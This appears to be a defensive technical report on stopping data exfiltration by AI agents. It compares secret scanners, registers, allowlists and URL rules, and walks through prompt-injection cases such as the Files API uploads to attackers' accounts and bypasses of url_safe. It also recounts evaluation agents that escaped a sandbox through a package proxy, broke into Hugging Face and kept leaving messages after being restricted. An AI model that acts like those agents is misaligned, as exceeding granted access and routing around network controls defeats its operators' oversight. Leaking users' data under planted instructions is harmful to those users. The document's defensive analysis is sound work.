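A pattern, written as a regular expression, describes the form of a string. The pattern for Larkbox keys is `demo_[A-Za-z0-9]{24}`, which matches the prefix `demo_` followed by 24 letters or digits. It finds the key in the Larkbox leak whatever the parameter's name, and it works for every Larkbox customer because the detector needs only the key's format. This method suits keys with a distinctive prefix but does not work for passwords, which have no fixed format.

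A small mistake in a pattern can make a scanner miss keys in URLs. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* varied the text around each key and found that Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, recognised six of nine kinds of key only if the next character was on a short list. The list included quotation marks, spaces and semicolons but not the ampersand, which separates parameters in a query string. Gitleaks therefore missed those keys whenever another parameter followed. A Larkbox rule written the same way would catch the leak only if the key came last in the address.

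TruffleHog, another popular scanner, had no trouble with the surrounding characters, but it found an Amazon access key only when the matching secret was in the same file. Requiring both presumably reduces false alarms, but an agent can send the key and the secret in separate requests.

### How accurate secret scanners are

Nearly all tests of these scanners use source code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories and compared the results with SecretBench, a set of 97,479 candidate strings, of which people had labelled 15,084 as real secrets. None of the nine had both high precision and high recall (the share of real secrets that a scanner finds). SpectralOps found 67% of the distinct secrets but raised 1.5 million alerts, of which about 4,800 were correct.

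Some of the false alarms would also affect agents. TruffleHog had a pattern for GitLab tokens that accepted 20 to 22 letters, digits or hyphens near the word "gitlab". It matched `add-a-file-using-the-` in the URL of a GitLab documentation page, the sort of page that a coding agent looks up.

The recall figures are probably too high for secrets in general, because SecretBench used 761 patterns to collect its candidates. Secrets that none of those patterns match are missing from the collection, so failing to detect them doesn't lower a scanner's measured recall.

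Three years later, *SecretSifter* compared nine scanners, including its own, on 198 values from the web pages and scripts of one organisation. *Boundary-Mutation Testing* used 400 artificial keys of ten kinds and 700 harmless lines.

| Study | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues, public code | GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% |
| | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
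| *SecretSifter*, web content | The study's own scanner | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| | SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| *Boundary-Mutation Testing*, artificial keys | Gitleaks | 100% | 80% to 90% |
| | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |

TruffleHog's precision ranges from 6% to 100%. Part of this range comes from differences in version and settings, since Basak and colleagues had switched on its entropy test, but much of it must come from the material scanned. None of these figures can serve as an estimate for an agent's requests. *Boundary-Mutation Testing* does not rank the scanners, because each one found either all the keys of a given kind or none, so the test amounted to ten observations rather than 400.

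The scanner's lead in *SecretSifter* should also be discounted somewhat, because the scanner's developer ran the comparison and already knew which kinds of key the organisation used. When he gave six extra patterns to the competitors that accept custom rules, the best of them did about as well as his scanner on the unencrypted values. So a team that knows which keys its agents hold may gain more by writing patterns for those keys than by switching scanners.

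Scanners do badly on secrets without a recognisable format. *AssetHarvester* (2024) tested the nine scanners from the 2023 comparison on 2,114 database credentials, and all had a precision below 50% and a recall below 41%. The study's own tool achieved 92% precision and 90% recall by tracing which values in a program reach the functions that open a database. A monitor that has only the finished request can't do this, because the request doesn't include the program that produced the value.

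Agents also add a source of false alarms, because they may try out a sample command without replacing its placeholder API key. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found strings resembling API keys in 1,380 real conversations with a chatbot, but many of the strings were placeholders that the chatbot had written for the user to replace.

### Exact matching against a register

A detector that has a list of the actual secrets can search the request for them directly, without recognising their format. It can find a password made of ordinary words as reliably as a random key, and placeholders never match the list.

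The register can store hashes instead of readable secrets. A hash function always turns the same text into the same fixed-length number, and a good one makes it impractical to recover the text from the number. For the Larkbox key, the register needs only the hash and the key's length, 29 characters. To check an address of 65 characters, the detector takes characters 1 to 29, then 2 to 30, and so on, then hashes each of the 37 resulting strings and looks up each hash in the register. It must make a separate pass for each different length of secret.

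A match on a long random value is almost never a coincidence, but a match on a short value can easily be one. Suppose a company registers 10,000 six-digit customer numbers with the detector. A harmless 20-digit number in a URL contains 15 six-digit strings, each with a 1% chance of being on the list, so the detector would flag about 14% of such URLs by accident.

A register also contains only the secrets found by the search used to fill it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. It points out that credentials can be in a skill's written instructions, in script output that the model reads, or in environment variables. Scanners for source code don't cover these places. An agent may also receive a new secret during a task, such as a temporary login token, which a register made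 earlier can't contain.

### Fingerprints of document fragments

An agent that leaks a document rarely sends an exact copy of the whole file. Fingerprinting divides the document into short overlapping fragments and keeps a hash of each, so the detector can find a copied passage inside a longer text.

Suppose a private memo contains the sentence "We plan to buy Fernhill in March", and an agent sends "They plan to buy Fernhill in May" in a URL. The detector first converts the text to lower case and turns the plus signs or codes between the words back into spaces. It then takes every run of three words. For this example, a simple hash will do. Give each letter its position in the alphabet, add up the letters of each word, and combine the sums *a*, *b* and *c* of the three words as

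*h* = *a* + 2*b* + 3*c*

For "we plan to", the sums are 28, 43 and 35, so *h* = 28 + 86 + 105 = 219.

| Fragment of the memo | Hash | Fragment of the request | Hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| we plan to | 219 | they plan to | 249 | No |
| plan to buy | 257 | plan to buy | 257 | Yes |
| to buy fernhill | 383 | to buy fernhill | 383 | Yes |
| buy fernhill in | 285 | buy fernhill in | 285 | Yes |
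| fernhill in march | 259 | fernhill in may | 247 | No |

Three of the five fragments match, even though the agent changed the first and last words. A real detector uses a hash with far more possible values, so different fragments almost never have the same hash.

Keeping every hash from a large archive takes a lot of space. A detector can save space by winnowing, which keeps only the smallest hash in each group of neighbours. With groups of three, it keeps 219, 257 and 259 from the memo and 249, 257 and 247 from the request, so the two still share 257. A copied run of five words guarantees a shared hash because it contains three whole fragments, and the smallest of their hashes is the same in both texts. Larger groups save more space but can miss shorter copied passages.

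Fragment length involves a similar trade-off. "Plan to buy" would also match a search by someone who plans to buy a laptop and wants advice, so a detector that uses three-word fragments should require several matches. Longer fragments produce fewer coincidental matches, but changing one word alters more fragments. If the agent sends "Fernhill deal due in spring" instead, no three-word fragment matches, although the meaning has hardly changed.

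### Trained classifiers

A classifier has to be trained on many labelled examples, but it can take context into account and doesn't need a format for each kind of key or a list of sensitive values. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes a model that marks sensitive passages in text and has a label for secrets. OpenAI tests it on CredData, a collection of code files, partly to check that it finds real credentials without flagging placeholders and random-looking strings.

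Published scores for such models often overstate how well they would work in practice. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 reached an F1 score of 0.985 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). However, half of the 3,000 test strings were secrets. If the model's precision and recall on this test were both 98.5%, only about 6% of its alarms would be real in a collection with one secret in every 1,000 strings.

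Duplicates in the data can also inflate the scores, because a model may be tested on examples it has already memorised. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, found that in 69% of SecretBench entries, the code around the candidate was identical to that in another entry. They trained models on the 200 characters before and after each candidate and tested them on entries without duplicates. The recall of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell from 86% to 56%. The recall of GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell only from 98% to 92%.

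Even the lower figures may not carry over to web requests. These models had 400 characters of code as context, whereas the context for a value in a URL is a host, a path and a parameter name, which often total a few dozen characters.

Tests on agents are scarce. AgentShield compared seven security products on 537 cases, and a classifier from the company Deepset caught 95.4% of the exfiltration cases. It also wrongly rejected about 37% of the harmless cases, based on its score of 63.1% under the benchmark's penalty formula. A product with an undisclosed method came first, with no false alarms. The scores combine exfiltration cases of every kind, so they are weak evidence about exfiltration through curl.

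### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret, or honeytoken, is a fake credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. An alarm when an agent sends a decoy or tries to log in with it is much better evidence of a violation than an alarm when the agent reads one, because an agent may read a whole configuration file, decoys included, to find one setting. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes any interaction with a honeytoken as an unambiguous violation of policy, which is too strong for agents. A decoy might also catch an agent when no attacker is involved, such as Anthropic's agent that searched configuration files for other tokens after an authentication error.

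*Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives a formula for the chance of catching a theft. If the agent can read *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and sends one of them at random, then

probability of detection = *k*(1 − *β*) / (*m* + *k*)

where *β* is the detector's miss rate for a decoy that does leave. With one real key, three decoys and a miss rate of 1%, the probability is 74%. Nine decoys raise it to 89%. An agent that sends the entire file sends every decoy with it.

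The formula assumes that the agent can't tell which credential is real, but in the Larkbox example it can. The variable is called `LARKBOX_KEY`, and the program works with only one value, so an instruction to send the Larkbox key would get the real one. Decoys work better against a thief who collects any credentials they find.

A thief may also try to recognise decoys by their form. *PHANTOM* generates decoys that imitate an organisation's naming habits. Its three models of an attacker's scanner flagged 13% of these decoys, compared with 39.1% of decoys made from a template.

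If a decoy is a working account with no privileges, the service that issued it can raise an alarm when someone tries to use it. None of the other methods has this advantage. The alarm comes after the theft, but it requires no access to the agent's traffic. It works even if the decoy was encoded or split on the way out, because the thief has to restore it before using it. *PHANTOM* notes that the alarm can also reveal part of the attacker's infrastructure.

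### Reading encrypted requests

All these methods except the alarm at the service need a readable copy of the request. A decrypting proxy obtains one by creating a certificate in the server's name and signing it with the proxy's own certificate authority. If the machine trusts that authority, the program normally accepts the certificate and encrypts its request in a way the proxy can decrypt.

The desktop version of the scanner in *SecretSifter* works this way, and the operator has to set the machine to trust a certificate authority that the scanner generates locally. Its browser extension doesn't need the certificate because it reads the traffic inside Chrome, where it is not yet encrypted. A check inside an agent's fetch tool doesn't need one either, because it can read the request before it is encrypted.

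*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews research on what the sizes and timing of encrypted messages reveal without decryption. One system, AgentPrint, identified which agent had produced a recording of traffic with an F1 score of 0.866. In another study, researchers inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses. But such methods need models trained for each agent and provider, and their results are only probable. Detecting an agent or its topic also doesn't show whether a particular request contains a particular key.

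### Data in a changed form

Decoding a request before the search helps only with encodings that the detector's developers foresaw. With a register of the secrets, the detector can instead compute the usual encoded forms of each one in advance and search for those, but the same limit applies.

In *SecretSifter*, 37 of the 198 values were encrypted configuration data in a format that web developers commonly use. The scanners that relied only on patterns flagged none of them. The study's own scanner found all 37 because its developer had written a decryption routine for that format and the key was in the same web content. This method requires the key, which an attacker sending out encrypted data has no reason to include.

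Pipelock's failure with doubly encoded request bodies is another example. Pipelock also missed a token in a header because its pattern didn't cover that token's format. Both faults are easy to fix once they are found.

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* compared more tolerant kinds of matching on text written by a language model under attack.

| Method | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact string | 0.51 | 8% |
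| Search that allows small differences | 0.62 | 11% |
| Comparison of meaning | 0.79 | 9% |

Comparing meaning did best, and it is the only one of the three methods that might also detect a paraphrased memo. But its 9% false positive rate would make it unusable on ordinary traffic if a person had to read the alarms. In a separate test, searching for decoys raised no false alarms but caught only 30% of attacks. The study, by Chauhan and Revankar, covered only the model's written answers. They call credentials in tool-call arguments a severe blind spot and recommend applying the same checks there.

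They also tested 50 conversations, all written for the study, in which a secret leaked a little at a time. A search for the exact string caught none, a search for decoys caught 6%, and a cumulative monitor caught 90%. For each answer, a trained model estimates how much better the answer fits the real secret than 16 substitutes, and the monitor adds up these scores until they reach a limit of 10 bits. One answer can score at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits, so the monitor needs at least three answers and can't stop a leak in a single message. It missed conversations in which most of the leaking happened early and the session ended soon afterwards. The 90% result justifies investigating the method further, but a test on only 50 artificial conversations doesn't show how well it would work on real traffic.

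### New copies of the secrets

A register puts an organisation's most valuable secrets in one place, and the detector needs constant access to it. Hashing protects a key of 24 random characters, because nobody can try all the possibilities, but not a six-digit customer number, because a thief who steals the register can compute all million hashes in a moment. The detector can prevent this by mixing a secret value into every hash, but it then has to store that value too. Fingerprints of short, predictable sentences can be guessed in the same way. Patterns carry less risk because they reveal only the format, although Chauhan and Revankar advise treating even a statistical model of an organisation's credentials as sensitive.

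The decrypting proxy is also a target, because every password and key that the agent legitimately uses passes through it in readable form. According to Cloudflare's *Data loss prevention*, the company's scanner keeps the content it examines in encrypted memory and doesn't write it to disk. To review an alarm, customers can have the scanner save encrypted copies of the matching content or export the complete request. An exported request contains the secret that set off the alarm, so the log holding it needs as much protection as the register.

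Sending alarms to an AI model for a second check creates another copy of the matched value. The scanner in *SecretSifter* can do this, though the feature is off by default. It shortens only matched values longer than 40 characters, so the 29-character Larkbox key would go to the outside model in full. The developer recommends using a model on the operator's own machine for confidential work.

### The two approaches side by side

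The parameter tests compared below are Lan and colleagues' keyword and entropy filters, plus a rule that flags every file upload. The content tests all run at a decrypting proxy and check requests against the Larkbox pattern, a register that contains the developer's key, and fingerprints of the company's private documents.

| Request | Leak? | Parameter tests | Content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkbox key in the URL, sent to `files.example.net` | Yes | Flag it, because the value looks random | Flag it, because the pattern and the register both match |
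| The same key, encoded | Yes | Flag it if the encoded value still looks random enough | Flag it only if the detector reverses that encoding |
| "Fernhill deal due in spring" in a URL | Yes | Miss it, because it resembles a short search phrase | Miss it, because no fragment matches the memo |
| Download through a signed link | No | Flag it, because a parameter name contains `credential` | Allow it, because nothing matches |
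| Upload of `test.txt` to Larkbox, as the developer asked | No | Flag it, because it is a file upload | Flag it, because the real key is in a header |
| The 63-character search about curl errors | No | Flag it, because a long question has high entropy | Allow it, because nothing matches |

The parameter tests flag all three harmless requests, and the content tests flag one. Content matching doesn't check whether parameters look strange, so it should be much more precise on traffic full of signed links and long searches, provided that the patterns are narrow. A general scanner might well flag the signed link too, since its `X-Amz-Credential` parameter contains an Amazon key ID, which has a recognisable format but isn't secret.

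The content tests do well in the table partly because the developer's key happens to be in the register. If the agent found a forgotten key for another service in an old file, and that key was unregistered and had no distinctive prefix, the content tests would have nothing to match. The parameter tests might still flag the key for its randomness, but they would flag a session token for the same reason and couldn't tell the two apart.

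It therefore makes sense to block a request immediately if it contains a value in the register, and to check it further if it contains a random-looking value. Neither approach can detect the paraphrased memo, even when both are used.

Both approaches also flag the upload that the developer asked for. The register can solve this by storing the hosts that may receive each secret. If it lists `api.example.com` for the Larkbox key, the detector would allow requests that send the key there and still block those that send it to `files.example.net`.

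## Checking where a request goes and where its address came from

A list of permitted hosts, or allowlist, can apply to every request, whether or not a detector recognises a secret in it. The Larkbox leak goes to `files.example.net`, so it fails if the agent may contact only `docs.example.com` and `api.example.com`. It still fails if the agent encodes the key, splits it or sends a paraphrased memo instead. An allowlist stopped every attempt in the experiment by Lan and colleagues, but the attacker's server was not on the list. Allowlists are much less effective when an attacker can use a server that is on the list.

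### How a proxy enforces an allowlist

The operator removes every route out of the agent's environment except one to a proxy. To reach `files.example.net`, curl must send the proxy a request to connect to that host. The proxy opens the connection only if the host name is on the allowlist. It doesn't need to decrypt anything, because curl sends the host name before encryption starts. The same check covers requests sent from a Python script's own code, which command-line rules miss.

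NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outgoing connections as one of three mandatory protections for coding agents. NVIDIA recommends allowing a narrow list of connections, asking the user to approve any others, and keeping a company-wide list of blocked hosts that users can't override. Each approval should cover only one connection, so an allowlist that is too narrow would produce many approval requests, which users tend to accept without reading.

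DNS lookups can also carry data, and a web proxy doesn't handle the ones an agent makes directly. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent that let data out this way, because the agent could run programs such as `ping` and `nslookup` without approval. NVIDIA advises restricting lookups to designated servers, but data can still get out if those servers pass lookups on to the attacker's server. If an agent reaches the web only through a proxy, the proxy looks up outside names for it, so the operator can refuse all such lookups from the agent itself.

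The model's judgement of a destination can't replace a list. In the same tests, Claude refused to contact services known for security testing but contacted an unfamiliar domain.

### Redirects

OpenAI points out that a link can start on a trusted site and redirect to an attacker's. Whether this gets past an allowlist depends on where the check happens. If a fetch tool checks only the address in the tool call and then follows redirects automatically, nothing checks the second host. If all traffic passes through a proxy, the redirected request reaches it as a new connection, which the proxy blocks unless the new host is also on the allowlist. A fetch tool can also block the redirect by checking each new address before requesting it. The developer documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes this approach.

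This works only for whoever controls the fetching. Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that a certain form of address on claude.com forwarded visitors to any site. Google's advertising system approves links by host name, so an attacker could buy a search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address but led somewhere else. The redirect brought a victim to hidden instructions and did not carry data out, but the mistake was the same, since Google approved one host and the visitor ended up on another.

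### Permitted services that accept data from anyone

An allowlist protects data only if outsiders can't read what arrives at the permitted hosts. Many services exist precisely so that any customer can collect data there. Three cases that Willison describes show how such hosts end up on a list:

| Product | Permitted host | How an outsider could read the data |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce (September 2025) | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it and read the server's logs |
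| Google Antigravity (November 2025) | `webhook.site` | Anyone can create an address there and watch the requests that arrive |
| Superhuman's e-mail assistant (January 2026) | `docs.google.com` | Google Forms saved data from a GET request for the form's owner |

In the Salesforce and Superhuman cases, the list was a content security policy, which tells a browser where a web application may load images and other material from. Salesforce's entry was presumably safe when somebody added it, so a list needs regular checks even if it was written carefully. Google could easily have avoided the Antigravity problem, because `webhook.site` is designed to record other people's requests.

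The Superhuman case is the hardest to prevent. The forms share a host with huge numbers of ordinary documents, so a company that uses Google's office software can hardly block that host. Restricting HTTP methods would not have helped either. Codex lets developers choose which domains and HTTP methods to permit, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Allowing only GET would stop most file uploads, but the data in this case left in a GET request.

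### Anthropic's Files API

Anthropic's own service is the clearest example of a permitted host that an attacker can use. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Johann Rehberger examined the environment in which the Claude chat assistant runs code. Its default network setting, "Package managers only", allowed connections to a short list of hosts from which Claude could install software. The first entry was `api.anthropic.com`, the address developers use to access Anthropic's models.

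That interface includes the Files API, which stores uploaded files. The API key in a request determines whose account receives the file. Rehberger planted instructions in a document and included a key to his own account. When the user asked for a summary of the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and used that key to upload it to Rehberger's account. Claude often refused, partly because the instructions contained a readable API key, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked. According to Anthropic's documentation, a single upload can be as large as 30 MB.

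He reported the problem on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later, the company said this was a mistake and that such leaks were in scope.

The same route stayed open in other products. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the leak with a curl command. The agent uploaded a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and no step required the user's approval. This test used Claude Haiku, a small model, but in a second test the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* says Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine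 to restrict file access.

In March 2026, Luz used the Files API to take data from an ordinary Claude chat with no extra tools connected. He last updated his account in late May, seven months after Rehberger's report, and wrote that Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the other issues.

Suppose Larkbox stores files in the same way, and an attacker has opened a Larkbox account. The agent could then make either of these uploads:

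| Upload to `api.example.com` | Allowlist | Search for the developer's key | Who receives the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer's key | Allows it | Match | The developer |
| With the attacker's key | Allows it | No match | The attacker |

Here, a register of the developer's secrets flags the legitimate upload because it contains the developer's key. It misses the theft, which uses a different key, unless the uploaded file happens to contain a registered value. A pattern for Larkbox keys matches both uploads. It is more useful to require every request to Larkbox to carry the developer's own key and no other. Rehberger proposed the equivalent for Anthropic, a sandbox that can communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

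Enforcing such a rule requires reading the request, so the operator needs a decrypting proxy or the service's help. The proxy could also add the key to the request, which fits NVIDIA's recommendation to supply secrets from outside the agent's environment so that the agent never has them. If the proxy also deletes any key that the agent put in the request, a stranger's key never reaches the service. Keeping the key from the agent would prevent the original Larkbox leak as well, because the agent would have no key to send. But the operator has to know where each service expects its credentials, and some expect them in the address or the body instead of a header.

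Like keys, other parameters can determine who can read the data, such as the repository name on a code-hosting site or the form identifier on Google Forms. A monitor that checks only the host misses all of these parameters.

### A package proxy with its own internet connection

Coding agents often need to install software packages. To avoid opening the sandbox to every public package source, an operator can run an internal proxy that downloads and caches packages. The agent's allowlist may then contain only one internal host, which looks very safe.

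OpenAI used this arrangement for security evaluations in which its agents were not meant to have internet access. In July 2026, some of those agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had identified the service the agents exploited as Artifactory, a package proxy made by JFrog. According to OpenAI's incident report, the network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, which had the outside connection that the sandbox lacked.

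GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes that an agent gains the network access of any permitted service it can take over. GitLab advises letting the package proxy connect only to the package sources it serves, and blocking its administrative functions, which an agent installing software never needs. It also suggests monitoring the proxy for long connections, large outbound transfers and repeated requests for packages that don't exist. This monitoring should raise few false alarms, because package downloads are much more uniform than web browsing.

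The proxy could also store data, which made it a channel even without its internet connection. Agents in separate runs had left each other messages in files on Artifactory since May. OpenAI restricted the kinds of requests they could make to it on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents were leaving messages in folder names instead. The agents were looking for help with their tasks, and no outsider was collecting the messages, but a service that lets a client create folders can hold data for anyone who can read the folder names.

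Few agents can find an unknown vulnerability in a commercial product, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would escape this way. GitLab's measures take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if such escapes almost never happen.

### Leaks through published output

Sometimes the product that runs an agent publishes the agent's output, so a leak requires no extra request. Elad Meged of Novee Security studied agents that respond to bug reports and proposed changes in public code repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how these agents can leak secrets. The agent reads an outsider's proposal and takes some commands from it. The workflow approves the commands because they appear safe, then posts the output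 in the public discussion, where the outsider can read it.

Meged reported several such flaws in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in these workflows. Anthropic fixed each one and paid him for the reports, but he kept finding others. In the last round, he recovered secrets with "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". An allowlist doesn't help here because the workflow is supposed to post its results.

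Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a related problem in May 2026. Willison reports that the agent could send e-mail to its user's inbox without approval, presumably because such messages seemed harmless. These messages could contain images from outside servers, so opening one could leak data, as in the ChatGPT image leak of 2023.

Meged advises teams to trace every path from the agent's output to a later stage with different privileges, and to check the output again at that stage. For example, a workflow could search the agent's reply for registered secrets before posting it. This search can miss encoded secrets, so it is safer to keep secrets out of any workflow that handles outsiders' text and publishes the result.

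### OpenAI's index of public addresses

An allowlist treats every address on a host the same, though only some of them contain private data. In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter rule for ChatGPT, under which the agent may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address was already public, independently of any user's conversation.

OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the web by following links, as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data, and it records the addresses it finds in an index. When ChatGPT is about to fetch a URL, the system looks for it in the index. If the URL is there, ChatGPT opens the page or loads the image without asking the user. If not, the system treats the URL as unverified and either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.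 The warning displays the address and lets the user open or copy it.

The reason for the rule is that nobody can have written a conversation's private data into an address that was in the index before the conversation began. The Larkbox leak has a key in its query string, so its full address is almost certainly missing from the index. Encoding the key, or attaching it to a link on a trusted site that redirects elsewhere, also produces an address the crawler has never seen. No one has to set an entropy threshold or register the key. The rule also applies to the paraphrased memo that both the parameter tests and the content tests missed.

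OpenAI claims to guarantee only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data in the URLs it fetches. A user can still approve a bad link after seeing the warning, and the guarantee doesn't cover data sent in a form, an upload or a header. OpenAI also says that an indexed page may contain false information or hostile instructions.

A check limited to the URL can miss leaks from agents that operate a browser, because these agents can also type data into pages. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (2026) tested twelve language models in three agent frameworks on websites designed to collect data in thirty different ways. The sites induced agents to leak data through ordinary web design, without prompt injection or hidden text. An attacker could let a crawler index such a site, and a check on its address would then not block anything the agent typed into the page.

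### The companion paper and what came before it

OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* gives the technical details. Rehberger discusses the paper and the history of the problem in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He reported the image leak in ChatGPT in early 2023, but OpenAI showed little interest. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat and restricted image loading there that May.

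OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` in December 2023, but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger found ways around it and noticed that the macOS and iOS apps did not use it. The security company Tenable also bypassed the check, and found that it always approved addresses on bing.com. Approving every address on a host has the same problems as any allowlist. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, and the paper describes the result.

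As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT makes an exception to the rule by treating any address the user enters in a message as safe for the rest of the chat. This seems reasonable, because people expect to open links they have pasted, but it also means that a user who pastes a link from a hostile e-mail has approved it.

The paper acknowledges that an agent can still leak data through its choice of indexed pages, as Rehberger described in 2023. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each fetched page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either measure would slow such a leak only slightly.

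He still considers the rule a significant improvement. His remaining worry is that a developer at OpenAI who adds a new feature may not know the check exists.

### Safe Url

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* described the check under the name Safe Url and explained how it fits with other defences. OpenAI treats a leak as a path from a source, such as a web page that can influence the agent, to a sink, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. Following a link and sending a message are both sinks. The company expects some hostile text to get past its filters, so it concentrates on restricting the sinks.

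In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack that used an e-mail resembling routine office business. The e-mail asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that systems that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually don't catch such messages, because detecting them is as difficult as detecting a lie.

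According to OpenAI, most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. It either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. It also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, a feature that writes long reports from web sources. Small applications that ChatGPT builds for a user run in a sandbox that asks for consent before any unexpected communication.

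OpenAI says Safe Url detects when information from the conversation would be sent to a third party. The index check by itself shows only that an address is not known to be public. An unfamiliar address may contain a stolen key or belong to a newly published page, so users will probably see some warnings about links that carry nothing private.

There is little independent evidence of how well the whole system works. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found no leaks in 48 valid trials of an attack on the ChatGPT product, though the product's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6% with so few trials. The same attack on the underlying model alone succeeded in up to 100% of trials. The researchers could not observe the product's internal workings and do not attribute the difference to any one defence, so the result can't be credited to Safe Url.

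### Lockdown Mode

Users who want more protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. It restricts browsing to pages OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves the company's network. This should also stop leaks that encode data in the agent's choice of pages, provided opening a stored page never causes a new request to the original site.

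OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting that disables Deep Research and agent mode and stops ChatGPT from retrieving images and downloading files for analysis. With the setting on, search results may be out of date or missing. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and says that most users don't need it. Users can also turn it off for a single chat.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, so it doesn't protect a developer whose coding agent runs curl. In company accounts, administrators still control connected applications. OpenAI advises against enabling actions that write data, even in a trusted application, unless the administrator can confirm that outsiders won't see the result. That advice also applies to Copilot Cowork's e-mails and the public replies that Meged exploited. OpenAI doesn't claim that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and lists connected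 applications and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks.

### Claude's rule for web addresses

Anthropic's web-fetch tool decides whether to fetch an address by checking where it came from. Under the rule Anthropic published in September 2025, which Willison quotes in *Claude API*, Claude could fetch an address only if it had already appeared in the conversation. It could have appeared in a user message, in the result of a tool run by the developer's application, or in the results of an earlier search or fetch. Claude could not fetch an address it had composed itself or one that came from code running in Anthropic's own containers.

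The tool refuses to fetch an address that combines the attacker's host with the Larkbox key, because that address appears nowhere in the conversation until Claude writes it. Unlike OpenAI's index, this check needs no crawler and works for a page that went online a minute ago. It also allows addresses that no crawler has seen, including ones an attacker made up for a single victim.

Willison's main criticism is that an attacker's link can appear to come from the user, because many applications insert e-mails or documents into the message they send for the user. Results from the developer's own tools have a similar weakness, because the rule doesn't distinguish an address that a tool found from one that the agent had the tool produce. Developers can add an allowlist of domains, which Willison considers much stronger, though he notes that it is tricky to find domains that nobody can use to collect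 data.

In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had learned a Claude user's name, home city and employer from which permitted links Claude's web-fetching tool followed. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links in pages it has fetched.

### The cost to browsing and to APIs

All these rules also refuse harmless requests. The table shows what would happen to four requests, using Claude's rule as it stands after the July change.

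| Harmless request | Host allowlist | OpenAI's index | Claude's fetch rule | Stored pages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation page found by a search | Allowed if the host is listed | Allowed if indexed | Allowed | Allowed if stored |
| The next page of the manual, through a link on that page | Allowed if the host is listed | Allowed if indexed | Refused unless a search also returns it | Allowed if stored |
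| Signed download link that the user pasted | Allowed if the host is listed | Allowed, by Rehberger's account | Allowed | Unavailable |
| API address containing a new file number | Allowed if the host is listed | Unverified | Refused | Unavailable |

The second row shows the drawback of Anthropic's fix. Reading a manual usually means following links from its table of contents, and an agent that can't do so has to run a search for each page or ask the user for addresses. OpenAI's index works well for a manual that is public and fairly old, but badly for new pages, pages behind a login and search links that contain the user's own words.

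Measurements of this drawback are hard to find. Latent Space's *Why source access failed* counted 35 attempts by agents to open pages on github.com that failed with the status "safety_check", and 703 successful operations on the same site. That would be a failure rate of about 5%, but the successes may involve different pages, and the status doesn't show that a rule about addresses caused the failures.

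A rule against newly built addresses would make many APIs unusable, because the agent has to build new addresses to do what the user asked. An agent that asks a weather service for a forecast has to put the location in the address, and one that retrieves a file from Larkbox has to include the file's number. API calls like these therefore normally go through a shell or a dedicated tool, where the operator has only an allowlist and whatever checks apply to the parameters.

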